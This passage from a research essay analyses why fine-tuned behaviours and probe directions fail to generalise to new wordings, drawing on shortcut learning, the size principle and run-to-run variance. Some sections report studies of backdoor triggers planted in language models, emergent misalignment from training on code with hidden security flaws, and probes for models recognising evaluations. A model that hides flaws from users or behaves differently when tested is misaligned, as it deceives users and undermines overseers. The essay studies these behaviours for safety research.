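| Rule | *a* | *b* | *a*² + *b*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Concept only | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Mixture | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at the mixture if both weights start at zero. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so *a* grows twice as fast as *b*. This gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The score multiplies each weight by its feature's strength again, so the contributions are proportional to the squares of the strengths, with 4 points from the word and 1 from the concept.

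The next table shows the scores for this learner and for one with the strengths swapped.

| Sentence | Word 2, concept 1 | Word 1, concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "I am pregnant" | 5, reacts | 5, reacts |
| "My due date is coming up next month" | 1, misses it | 4, reacts |
| "There was a pregnant pause" | 4, false alarm | 1, ignores it |
| Neutral sentence | 0, ignores it | 0, ignores it |

Both learners have perfect training accuracy, but only the second works on new wordings. In general, a held-out wording gets *c*² / (*w*² + *c*²) of the trained wording's score, where *c* is the strength of the concept and *w* is the strength of the word. If the cutoff is half the trained score, the held-out wording is detected only when the concept is stronger than the word. A concept at 0.9 times the word's strength gives the held-out wording 45% of the trained score, and one at 1.1 times gives it 55%. So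 for two concepts with nearly the same activations, a learner could detect every held-out wording of one and none of the other.

A real model is nonlinear and has thousands of features. Its fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the change to those weights stays small, rather than the weights themselves.

### What makes a cue strong

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). They trained networks on artificial data with two features and varied the strength and reliability of each separately. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, the networks preferred the stronger one. When one feature was 64 times as strong but only 85% reliable, a network still relied on it far more than the best possible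 classifier would. Deeper networks were more biased toward the stronger feature.

Linear networks were nearly unbiased by this measure, which seems to contradict the two-weight example. The difference is probably that the two features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes predict different labels, and a linear learner can use those cases to work out how well each feature predicts the label. If a word and a meaning always occur together in training, there are no such cases to learn from.

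In a language model, availability depends largely on pretraining. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that they could predict a feature's influence on a model's decisions from how extractable the feature was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023).

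The measurements by Ait Hou and Hwa give a rough idea of the balance between word and meaning, which was 63% to 37% in the last layer of LLaMA-2-13B. A linear learner trained on one sentence scores new sentences by their similarity to it, so a synonym would get about 37% of the trained wording's score and fall below a cutoff set at half that score. Meaning could have a larger share for a behaviour that depends on activations at the end of the sentence.

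Models don't always prefer the shallower feature. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested models on prompts whose example labels matched two features equally well. When the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic, GPT-3 clearly favoured sentiment. Both features concern meaning, so what a model picks up also depends on which concepts it prefers. Adding simple explanations to the prompt helped to steer this choice.

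Adding a few counterexamples to the training set may not be enough to remove a shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derived how much weight a linear network gives to groups of examples of different sizes. Suppose half the training sentences are neutral and centred on zero, 45% contain "pregnant", and 5% mention a pregnancy indirectly. The two pregnancy groups are centred at a distance of 1 from zero, at right angles to each other, and every group has a variance of 0.05 in each direction. If the target score for both pregnancy groups is 1, the formula gives a score of 0.9 for the typical sentence containing "pregnant" but only 0.5 for the typical indirect one.

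If the sentences within each group were identical, both groups would score 1. The rare group scores lower because fitting it closely would also amplify the random variation among all the other sentences. Lim and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in networks trained on images, where features tied to the dominant group also develop first.

### Surface cues in trained classifiers

Language models pick up surface cues from real datasets too. *UNMASK* (2026) examined classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentence pairs that shared many words were more likely to be labelled "follows". Intervening on three measures of word overlap shifted the predicted probability of that label by 11 to 15 percentage points.

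A model can also rely on sentence structure as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) trained versions of OLMo-2 on artificial data in which each subject area had its own sentence templates. The models handled synonyms well as long as the template belonged to the right subject. With another subject's template, accuracy on the synonym version fell by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that swaps in synonyms but keeps the template would have missed this problem.

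In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of sentences while keeping their form. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A reader can infer from "If Nadia attends conference, she'll never watch Star Wars again" that Nadia has watched *Star Wars*, but can't infer this if the film in that sentence is *Titanic* instead.

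On changed sentences with "again", all four models were right less than 4% of the time. They did somewhat better on sentences with possessives, such as "his wetsuit", but the results varied widely. In one group of these sentences, Llama scored above 80% and DeBERTa scored zero.

Azin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the position of the key phrase rather than its content. The failures show that the models ignored a change that mattered, but other shortcuts would produce the same failures. A model could react to the shared words "Nadia" and "watch", or answer "follows" for every sentence with this structure.

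Fine-tuning wasn't the only cause either, since the models identified only 24 to 52% of the changed examples correctly before it. But it did add a new error. The researchers changed the first half of some sentences so that Sarah attended a film festival instead of a conference, which doesn't affect what follows from "again". Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were right on more than 80% of these items. Afterwards, Llama scored 47% and the other three scored less than 15%. Some training examples that combined a related first half with "again" were labelled "doesn't follow", and the models had probably learned to treat that combination as a cue for the label.

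### A memory that depends on the last few words

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) describes a system that depends on wording by design. The system stores facts about a user in a table inside the model and looks them up by the last few tokens of the text. Li wrote each of four facts into the table using one phrasing, then tested whether the model's top prediction was the right answer after each of five phrasings.

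The model was right in half of the 20 cases. It succeeded on all 4 trained phrasings but only 6 of the 16 rewordings.

| Phrasing used to store the fact | Rewordings that worked | Rewordings that failed |
|---|---|---|
| "My doctor's name is Dr." | "My doctor is Dr.", "My physician's name is Dr.", "My GP is Dr." | "Who is my doctor? Dr." |
| "Globex office hours start at" | "Globex starts work at", "Globex's day begins at" | "Globex opens at", "What time does Globex open? At" |
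| "Stark Industries headquarters is in" | "The Stark headquarters is in" | "Stark HQ is in", "Stark is based in", "Stark Industries is located in" |
| "My favorite spice is" | None | "My preferred spice is", "The spice I like most is", "My go-to spice is", "I love the spice" |

Li attributes the successes to overlap in the final tokens, which fits most of the table. "The Stark headquarters is in" has the same last three words as the stored phrasing and worked, while "Stark is based in" means the same but failed. However, "My preferred spice is" failed despite sharing its last two words with the stored phrasing, and "Globex's day begins at" worked despite sharing only "at", perhaps because an opening time is easy to guess.

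Writing each fact at all five phrasings made every case succeed, but it took five times as many writes and left no held-out phrasing to test whether the memory generalised. The percentages are also very imprecise because there were only four facts.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights that affect every input, so it isn't restricted to the final tokens in this way. The experiment is useful as an extreme case in which the concept contributes almost nothing to the lookup. Such a system can appear to understand paraphrases because many of them end alike. Similarly, a model that has learned a word cue can look better than it is when many of the paraphrases share that word.

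### Training without the obvious word

One way to weaken a cue is to leave it out of the training examples. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin and colleagues did this for the fruit trigger described earlier. They told a language model to rewrite ordinary requests to involve the concept while avoiding simple words for it, such as "fruit". Models trained with two other triggers, one combining fruit with snow sports and the other combining astrology with prophetic-sounding language, did at least as well as the fruit model, reacting to 96% and 91% of held-out requests with the trigger.

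These results could still depend on surface cues. A request for a programming interface was rewritten as one about "celestial influences" and "cosmic cycles", so a short list of astrological words might be enough to recognise the trigger. If the ordinary requests in the test weren't rewritten in the same way, an unnatural style would also distinguish the triggered requests from them.

Tests of the models' internals give better evidence that the models used the concept. The researchers searched for internal features that would make the fruit model refuse, using only requests without the trigger. The top two concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. This was still true when the researchers gave the method only the words "I won't answer", so the mention of fruit in the model's usual reply can't fully explain the result. In a blind test, Qin also identified the astrology trigger without seeing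 the training data.

Tim Hua, one of the researchers, described another failure in a comment on the report. The model was supposed to give odd advice about doing a chore at high speed whenever a user mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced this advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance.

The training examples may all have contained frustration with work, which would predict the advice just as well as wifi did. If so, the model learned a meaning, but the wrong one. This is only an anecdote, since the team mostly dismissed the experiment and Hua gave no detection rates. It still shows why avoiding the obvious word doesn't determine which concept a model will learn, because a set of examples usually shares several meanings.

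### When the general rule is easier

A model can also learn a broader rule than its training examples require. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, although a narrow rule about code would have fitted the training data.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared a narrow solution, in which a model misbehaves only on the training topic, with a general one, in which it misbehaves on other topics too. To get the narrow solution, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other topics. The general solution was more efficient, meaning it fit the training data better for a given size of weight change, and more stable, meaning it better withstood small disturbances to the weights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026),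 in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise this as showing that the general solution is much easier to achieve.

In the two-weight example, this is the case where the concept has a strength of 2. Using the stronger feature takes smaller weights, so the efficient rule is also the one that generalises.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better on other subjects. They found no strong example, and the differences between runs shrank as they sampled more answers. All the schedules may have led to the same solution, so this doesn't rule out a narrow one that is harder to reach.

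In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that, for a class of networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, the smallest weights that can compute a function are closely tied to the length of the shortest program for it. One short rule about pregnancy might then need smaller weights than a long list of phrases, but if the list has only two phrases, it could be the shorter program.

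Small weights don't guarantee generalisation either. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) studied networks that memorise their training data long before they generalise. An extra training signal that reflected the task's true structure helped them generalise, even though it raised the total weight size from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Forcing ordinary training to follow the same weight sizes didn't help in any of 15 runs, so the benefit came from the information about structure.

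The evidence from emergent misalignment also has weaknesses. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from FAR.AI, found a misalignment rate of only about 2%, with most of the effect coming from two questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to erase the misbehaviour almost immediately, but largely because the responses differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

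A model can also learn a behaviour that generalises to new subjects but still depends on particular wording in the prompt. Saxena's models gave harmful answers on subjects outside their training data, but almost only when the prompt contained the same unusual tags as the training examples. Held-out wordings test whether the condition that triggers a behaviour generalises too.

### Which concepts should carry over

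On this account, a concept generalises to new wording when its meaning is a stronger feature than any word, template or other cue that the training examples share. It can fail to generalise even if the model groups its different wordings well, because a distinctive word in the training set may be a stronger feature than the meaning. Varied examples should help by weakening such cues, which could explain the gains from paraphrase training on BAGEL.

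Research on biomedical terms fits the idea that existing links in the model matter. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned models to match terms with their official identifiers. The models got some unseen gene terms right, and gene identifiers resemble the terms they stand for. In two other vocabularies, where the identifiers are arbitrary codes, the models only memorised their training pairs.

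Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's state before fine-tuning matters. They used the model's activations from before it was trained on harmful answers to predict how harmful its response to each test question would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. Responses to the same question could still differ in harmfulness after training on different datasets, so the starting representation was only part of the explanation.

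The behaviour being trained may also matter. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents that could call tools such as Python, and placed irrelevant cues in their tasks. Agents that could already do the task learned a stronger false link between cue and tool when the cue's meaning suited the tool. If true triggers work this way, a model should learn to link "I don't like fruit" with fruit more easily than it links an invisible mark in a picture with pregnancy. This may partly explain why Qin and colleagues' toy triggers worked so well.

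This account also changes the expected effect of salience, one of the explanations Braun and colleagues suggest. A striking word should make the trained sentence easier to learn but make a held-out wording without that word harder to detect. "Antifa" is a striking word, which fits its poor result on OmniGen2 after training on one sentence, but not its good result on BAGEL.

The detection rate for held-out wordings doesn't show why a model misses them, so a better test would also include neutral chats that use a trained word with another meaning. In the two-weight example, a model that misses "My due date is coming up next month" also reacts to "There was a pregnant pause". A fine-tuned model that makes both errors has probably learned the word. If it misses the due date but correctly ignores the pause, it may have learned what the trained sentence means without connecting that meaning to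 the new wording.

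## How the choice of training phrasings changes what is learned

A developer with room for 600 training chats about pregnancy has to decide which sentences to put in them. The table gives four invented ways to choose those sentences, all with the same concept and amount of data.

| Choice | Chats that should trigger the reaction | Neutral chats |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | "I am pregnant", 600 times | Small talk |
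| More wordings | Six sentences that contain "pregnant", 100 times each | Small talk |
| More varied wordings | Six sentences, three of them without "pregnant", such as "My due date is coming up next month" | Small talk |
| Near misses added | The same six varied sentences | Small talk, some of it with "a pregnant pause" or "expecting a parcel" |

Braun and colleagues found that training on six sentences instead of one helped BAGEL much more consistently than OmniGen2. Because this change increased both the number of wordings and their variety, their results can't show which of the two mattered.

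### Fresh wording instead of repetition

Extra training phrasings can help just because a held-out phrasing resembles one of them, as in Li's lookup table. They can also change the rule a model learns.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares repetition with fresh wording on problems with worked solutions. One version of a model was trained on 579 problems several times, always with the same solution to each, and reached about 38% accuracy. Another was trained on the same problems with a different solution each time and reached 58%. A third was trained once on each of 4,480 different problems and reached 66%. New solutions to the same problems therefore gave most of the benefit of new problems. However, varying the solutions did not make the accuracy more durable. After a gentle round of further training, the version with varied solutions lost 33% of its accuracy, compared with 30%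 for the version with repeated solutions.

### One biography or five

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested the effects of new wording and new sentence order separately. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and generated six-sentence biographies from templates. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the other half.

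| What the model read about each person | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, with the same sentence order for everyone | 9.7 |
| One biography, with a random sentence order for each person | 4.4 |
| Five biographies in different words, in the same order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

Changing the order of the details in each biography helped more than changing the words. When the order never changes, a model can predict the employer from the details before it, such as the birth date and university, without connecting the employer to the person's name. Results from a probe supported this explanation. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer from the activation just after the name about 2% of the time, and succeeded only at the last token before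 the employer. In the model trained on five biographies per person, with varied words and order, the probe succeeded nearly every time right after the name.

The second row of the table shows that the variety has to apply to the same fact. The 100,000 biographies together contained the sentences in every order, but each person's details appeared in only one, and accuracy was even lower than with a fixed order. However, not every fact needs to be varied, because giving some people several varied biographies also raised accuracy for people who had only one.

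Mixing questions into training can also help, even without varied wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li included the questions about half of the people in the first phase of training, accuracy for the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. Similarly, the models in Blum and colleagues handled a new phrasing of a fact well if their training data had used that phrasing for other facts.

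According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which also uses these biographies, enough variation in the text is crucial for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorise sentences. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made pretrained models memorise invented facts, such as the name of Gene Finley's mother, with a meaningless symbol in place of the word "mother". They then fine-tuned each model on half of the facts, using a single ordinary wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

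With Qwen2.5-1.5B, one pass of this fine-tuning raised average accuracy on ten unseen wordings from 36% to 76%. More memorisation beforehand improved transfer. For facts about authors, the probability of the right answer given an unseen wording was 0.41 after 6 training passes over the facts and 0.69 after 20.

A large wording gap remained in the average probabilities across all types of fact. For facts left out of the fine-tuning, the right answer had a probability of 0.79 after the trained wording but only 0.17 after unseen wordings. Accuracy looks better partly because the right answer counts if it appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens.

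Two differences probably explain why one wording was enough for Wu and colleagues but not for Allen-Zhu and Li. The memorised facts in Wu and colleagues' study had no surrounding sentences, so the model had no fixed order to rely on. Their models had also been through ordinary pretraining, so they could already represent "Who is her mother?" and "Her mother is" as equivalent. A fine-tuning set with little variety can work if the model already represents the wordings as equivalent and the examples contain no easier cue to learn.

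### What an ideal learner would conclude

Even a perfectly rational learner can draw the wrong conclusion from a narrow set of examples. Tenenbaum and Griffiths described the reason in 2001 as the *size principle*. If someone picks examples at random from a category, a small category that contains them all explains them better than a large one does. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, give the formula. For *n* examples that all fit the category,

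probability of the examples = (1 / size of the category)ⁿ

If any example doesn't fit, the probability is zero.

Suppose there are 50 ways for someone to say they are pregnant, and 5 of them contain the word "pregnant". A learner sees three examples, all from those 5. If the category includes only those 5, the probability of drawing these examples is (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. If it includes all 50, the probability is (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000. The examples are therefore 1,000 times as probable under the narrow reading. Even if the full concept were initially considered 100 times as probable as the narrow one, the narrow reading would end up 10 times as probable after these examples.

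Training on "My due date is coming up next month" would rule out the narrow reading, in which the concept covers only sentences containing "pregnant", because this sentence doesn't use the word. One such example is more useful for this than any number of sentences that do.

A single example without the word "pregnant" doesn't prove the full concept of 50 wordings. The learner might also consider a category of 10 wordings, the 5 with "pregnant" and 5 about due dates. After four examples that fit both, the learner would favour the smaller category by (50/10)⁴, or 625 to 1, unless it considered such a mixture implausible to begin with. Using examples spread over the whole concept is therefore much better than adding a single example without "pregnant".

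The calculation also assumes random sampling. A developer who writes down the first few sentences that come to mind will often produce similar ones, whatever the category. A learner that accounted for this would not treat the similarity as evidence for a narrow category. It also wouldn't count a second pass over the same sentence as a new example. Ordinary fine-tuning makes no allowance for how the developer chose the sentences, and it updates the weights in the same way for a repeated sentence as for a new one.

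### Do language models follow the size principle?

Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for the size principle in data on many kinds of human judgement. The evidence for language models is mixed and comes from prompting.

Padmanabhan and colleagues used the number game, in which a computer program produces the numbers 2, 16 and 4, and the question is whether it would also produce 12. The numbers fit both "even numbers" and "powers of 2". Up to 100, there are 50 even numbers but only 7 powers of 2, so the size principle favours the powers of 2 by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. As people see more examples, their answers increasingly match the smallest category that fits.

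With a plain prompt, the five models tested showed little of this effect. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o came close to human behaviour when the prompt listed each number's properties, such as being even or a power of 2. It had already learned these properties but didn't use them to choose a category until the prompt listed them.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found the opposite error in o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. After a single example, it rarely accepted any other number. With four examples, its answers were about as close to the ideal learner's as people's were. Its answers best matched those of a learner that ignores how plausible each category was beforehand and picks the one that makes the examples most probable. After one example, that is the category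 containing only that example.

Some models accepted far too much and another far too little. Neither team fine-tuned a model, and the models they tested are well behind those of late 2026. Nobody appears to have tested whether fine-tuning follows the size principle.

A researcher could test whether a model follows the size principle by training it on three sentences that contain "pregnant", then on six and twelve, and measuring its reaction each time to sentences without the word. Under the size principle, the reaction should weaken as the number of training sentences grows. The learner described by Sorscher and colleagues, which only averages its examples, would instead approach a fixed error rate.

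### Variety can also strengthen the wrong rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the amount of data fixed and changed only its variety. They trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives this answer, and so does moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-clause rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

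All the training questions fitted both rules. The training set also contained statements that the models only had to copy, and these determined which rule the models learned. When the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", most models learned the main-clause rule. When the copied statements had clauses only at the end, no model learned it in any of the 50 training runs.

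The researchers then varied the number of sentence structures among 50,000 copied statements with a clause in the middle. With fewer than 5 structures, the models applied the correct rule to structures they had seen but failed on others. With 5 to 20, their behaviour was unstable. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule.

But when 99% of the copied statements had their clause at the end, more variety among the remaining 1% led the models to settle on the wrong rule. Variety made them adopt a general rule, and the most common kind of sentence in the data determined which one. By analogy, a large and varied set of sentences that nearly all contain "pregnant" could teach a model to react reliably to the word. The thresholds of 5 and 50 come from tiny models with a vocabulary of 72 words, so we can't use them to estimate how many paraphrases a developer needs.

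*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) gives another example of learning from repetitive sentences. Children who learn that balls are round and blocks are square eventually expect shape to matter for a new kind of object too. Cacioli trained models with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on sentences about invented objects, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." The shape word for blickets was always "mundi", while the colour and texture words varied.

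The models always chose the right shape word for the trained nouns. In the largest models, a linear probe identified a trained noun's shape 99.2% of the time. For new nouns, the models chose the right word 51 to 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Cacioli takes this as a failure to learn the general pattern, but the main test couldn't have shown success. The models had never seen the new noun with any shape, and both answer options were shape words, so even someone who knows that all members of a category share a shape couldn't tell which shape a "zull" has.

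A follow-up test was fairer because it first gave the models one sentence describing a zull. The average rank of the right shape word then improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the models had learned little specifically about zulls. This was partly because training had never updated the numbers that represent the new nouns, which left their activations almost identical. When Cacioli replaced those numbers with the ones for trained nouns, the activations became distinct again.

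The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from data in which some objects had a constant texture instead of a constant shape. Models predicted the texture word 98 to 100% of the time when the usual sentence frame came before it, but only 14 to 24% when given only the noun. They had apparently learned which kind of word follows which frame. Cacioli suggests that the small number of frames may have encouraged this. Expressions like "due date" are familiar to a pretrained model, so the problem with untrained nouns doesn't apply to them, but the problem with repetitive frames could.

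### Near misses

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) traces the idea of near misses in machine learning to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning.

A near miss, a negative example that contains the word but not the concept, can help a learner recognise new wordings of the concept. In the discussion of surface cues, the two-weight learner had to satisfy 2*a* + *b* = 5 to give "I am pregnant" a score of 5, where *a* is its weight on the word and *b* its weight on the concept. It ended up missing "My due date is coming up next month". Now add "There was a pregnant pause" to the neutral examples. Its score is 2*a*, because it contains only the word, and this has to be 0. The only solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = 5, so the sentence about the due date now scores 5.

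The near miss works so well here because the learner has no other cue to use. A real model could keep relying on the word "pregnant" and learn to make an exception when "pause" follows, or it could switch to another cue, such as sentences that begin with "I am". A near miss eliminates only the rules that would accept it. If a model has learned to react only to the exact sentence "I am pregnant", it already ignores "pregnant pause", so that example doesn't help it recognise sentences about due dates.

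Hamdan and Yuret measured how much a model learns from different negative examples. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, then picked the answer that was much more likely under the first copy than under the second. The original model scored 60%, the copy fine-tuned on correct answers scored 66%, and choosing answers by comparing the two copies scored 81%.

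Plausible wrong answers helped most. For example, when the task was to identify a compound, "salt water" helped more than a wrong answer to a different science question. Random text from an unrelated test helped least, though it still brought the score to 70%. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong answers.

Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much new science, so the knowledge must have been in the model already. This would fit the idea that negative examples push a model to use a distinction it already represents. But the copy trained on wrong answers may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help on this kind of test without any better grasp of science.

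Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to held-out wording in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*. They trained models to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have the same meaning. The training data was 3.3 million pairs of synonyms or of terms and definitions. They also trained some versions on slightly wrong definitions, generated from the correct ones with a set of rules.

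Before this training, the model couldn't tell correct definitions from negated ones. Its AUROC was 0.47, so it tended to place the negated definition slightly closer to the term. The main version trained with near misses reached 0.98. Across several tests of this kind, near misses raised AUROC by 0.19 to 0.46 but didn't make the models better at finding the right definition among many candidates.

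If trained triggers behave in the same way, near-miss examples will reduce false alarms more reliably than they close the gap between trained and held-out wording. To close that gap, a developer would still need positive examples in different words. Mohr and colleagues trained each version only once, though results on new material can vary a lot between identical runs.

### The same examples, different results

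In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2% on a new kind of pair, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

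The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier added on top of BERT. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among the same 100 models, those that generalised and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins. This means that gradually changing the weights of one kind into those of the other produces intermediate models that do worse on the training task. More training of the same sort is therefore unlikely to turn a failing model into a successful one.

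Even the order of the training examples can change what a model learns. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tested image models that started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in how training grouped and ordered the pictures. In the two setups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on all three tests with new kinds of picture, but one or two did much worse on all three.

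In grammar experiments, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained 50 models on each of five mixtures of sentences. Every model scored 100% on new sentences of the kind it was trained on. On sentences where the two grammar rules disagree, every model whose behaviour had settled scored either 100% or 0%. The mixture changed the odds of each outcome, but with some mixtures both outcomes occurred among models trained on exactly the same data, so the result of a particular run also depended on chance. Other models never settled and kept switching between the rules during training.

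A single run can make a small change in the data look decisive. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains the same effect for model size. When runs either succeed or fail, the result of one run or a few will probably be close to the most common outcome. If an extra paraphrase raises the chance of success only from 45 to 55%, the most common outcome changes from failure to success.

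Suppose two equally hard concepts each generalise in 60% of runs. With one run per concept, as in Braun and colleagues, only one of the two will generalise 48% of the time. A researcher would need about 32 runs per concept to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between a concept that generalises in 60% of runs and one that generalises in 90%.

Repeated runs would also show how much the choice of phrasings matters. A researcher could choose several sets of six training sentences for pregnancy and train five models on each, always testing on the same held-out sentences. If models trained on the same set score similarly and those trained on different sets don't, the choice of phrasings is responsible. If scores vary as much within a set as between sets, the researcher can't attribute a poor score to the phrasings.

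## Why probes and concept directions depend on the wording of their examples

Probes make it easier to see what the training examples contribute, because the language model stays unchanged. Two models fine-tuned on the same sentences can behave differently by chance, as the 100 versions of BERT did. But a concept direction calculated as a difference in averages is always the same for the same model and examples, so if two sets of examples give different directions in the same model, the difference comes from the examples.

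### One concept and 36 directions

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied concept directions for whether a prompt is a test. Researchers look for this concept inside models because a model that recognises an evaluation might behave differently in ordinary use. They usually calculate the direction from prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use.

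Noël wrote six evaluation introductions and six ordinary-use introductions, called framings. One evaluation framing said that human supervisors were watching the session for unusual behaviour. One ordinary-use framing said that the model was an agent partway through a job for a user. Pairing every evaluation framing with every ordinary-use framing gave 36 directions per model. The tasks that followed the framings were identical, character for character.

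In ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, two directions from the same pair of framings had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, even when Noël calculated them on different tasks. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in high-dimensional spaces would have a similarity near 0, so the 36 directions have something in common.

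About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary-use framing. The average similarity of 0.37 includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. The variance shares imply a similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for those pairs, and only 0.27 for pairs that share neither.

The angle between two directions doesn't directly show how many texts a probe would get wrong, but *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives a formula for a simple case. If the texts with and without the concept form two round clouds of equal size, their separation along a tilted direction equals their separation along the right direction multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For example, if the right direction has an AUROC of 0.95, a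 direction at a cosine of 0.37 to it would have an AUROC of 0.73, and one at a cosine of 0.27 would have 0.67.

A probe can lose less separation between classes than the change in a concept's direction would suggest. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to reasoning models fine-tuned from those base models. Fine-tuning had rotated the harmfulness direction by 31 to 35 degrees, which should have left the probes with 82 to 86% of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests. They kept 88 to 98%, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.011. Part of the rotation probably affected only features that the probes don't use.

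Noël's framings also differ in more than wording, because they describe different kinds of test, including a benchmark, a certification and a monitored trial. On the scale used earlier, a new framing is closer to another member of the category, like a papaya after apples and bananas, than to a synonym. Exact paraphrases might give much more similar directions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found something like this for truth in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Telling a model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction considerably, but different wordings of that instruction gave closely aligned directions.

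### More items or more framings

In Noël's experiment, a single task gave almost the same direction as all the tasks together (similarity 0.9925). This is probably because the same task appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels out, leaving the effect of the two framings. Each further task repeats that effect, much as training on "I am pregnant" 600 times repeats one example.

Extra items do help with some sets of examples. Noël repeated the measurement on a set released by Manek, another researcher who studies whether models recognise tests. Manek's items vary in form, so each one adds some new wording. The direction from one item had a similarity of only 0.138 to the direction from the full set, and directions from two halves of the set agreed at 0.931 rather than 0.9995.

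Framings also affect comparisons between models. Noël scored every direction on 400 other prompts, using the layer where AUROC was furthest from 0.5. Among four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in these scores. Much more of the variance came from the models ranking differently under different framings. When the same evaluation framing was paired with each of three ordinary-use framings, the correlation between score and model size was 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and Noël found both results among the 36 directions.

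A formula shows why more items can't solve this problem. If a researcher uses *k* framings and *n* sets of items,

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *F*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*k* × *n*))

Here *M* is the variance from consistent differences between models, *F* measures how much those differences change with the framing, *I* measures how much they change with the items, and *R* is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means another researcher using new framings and items would find the same differences between models, and 0 means the results would be unrelated.

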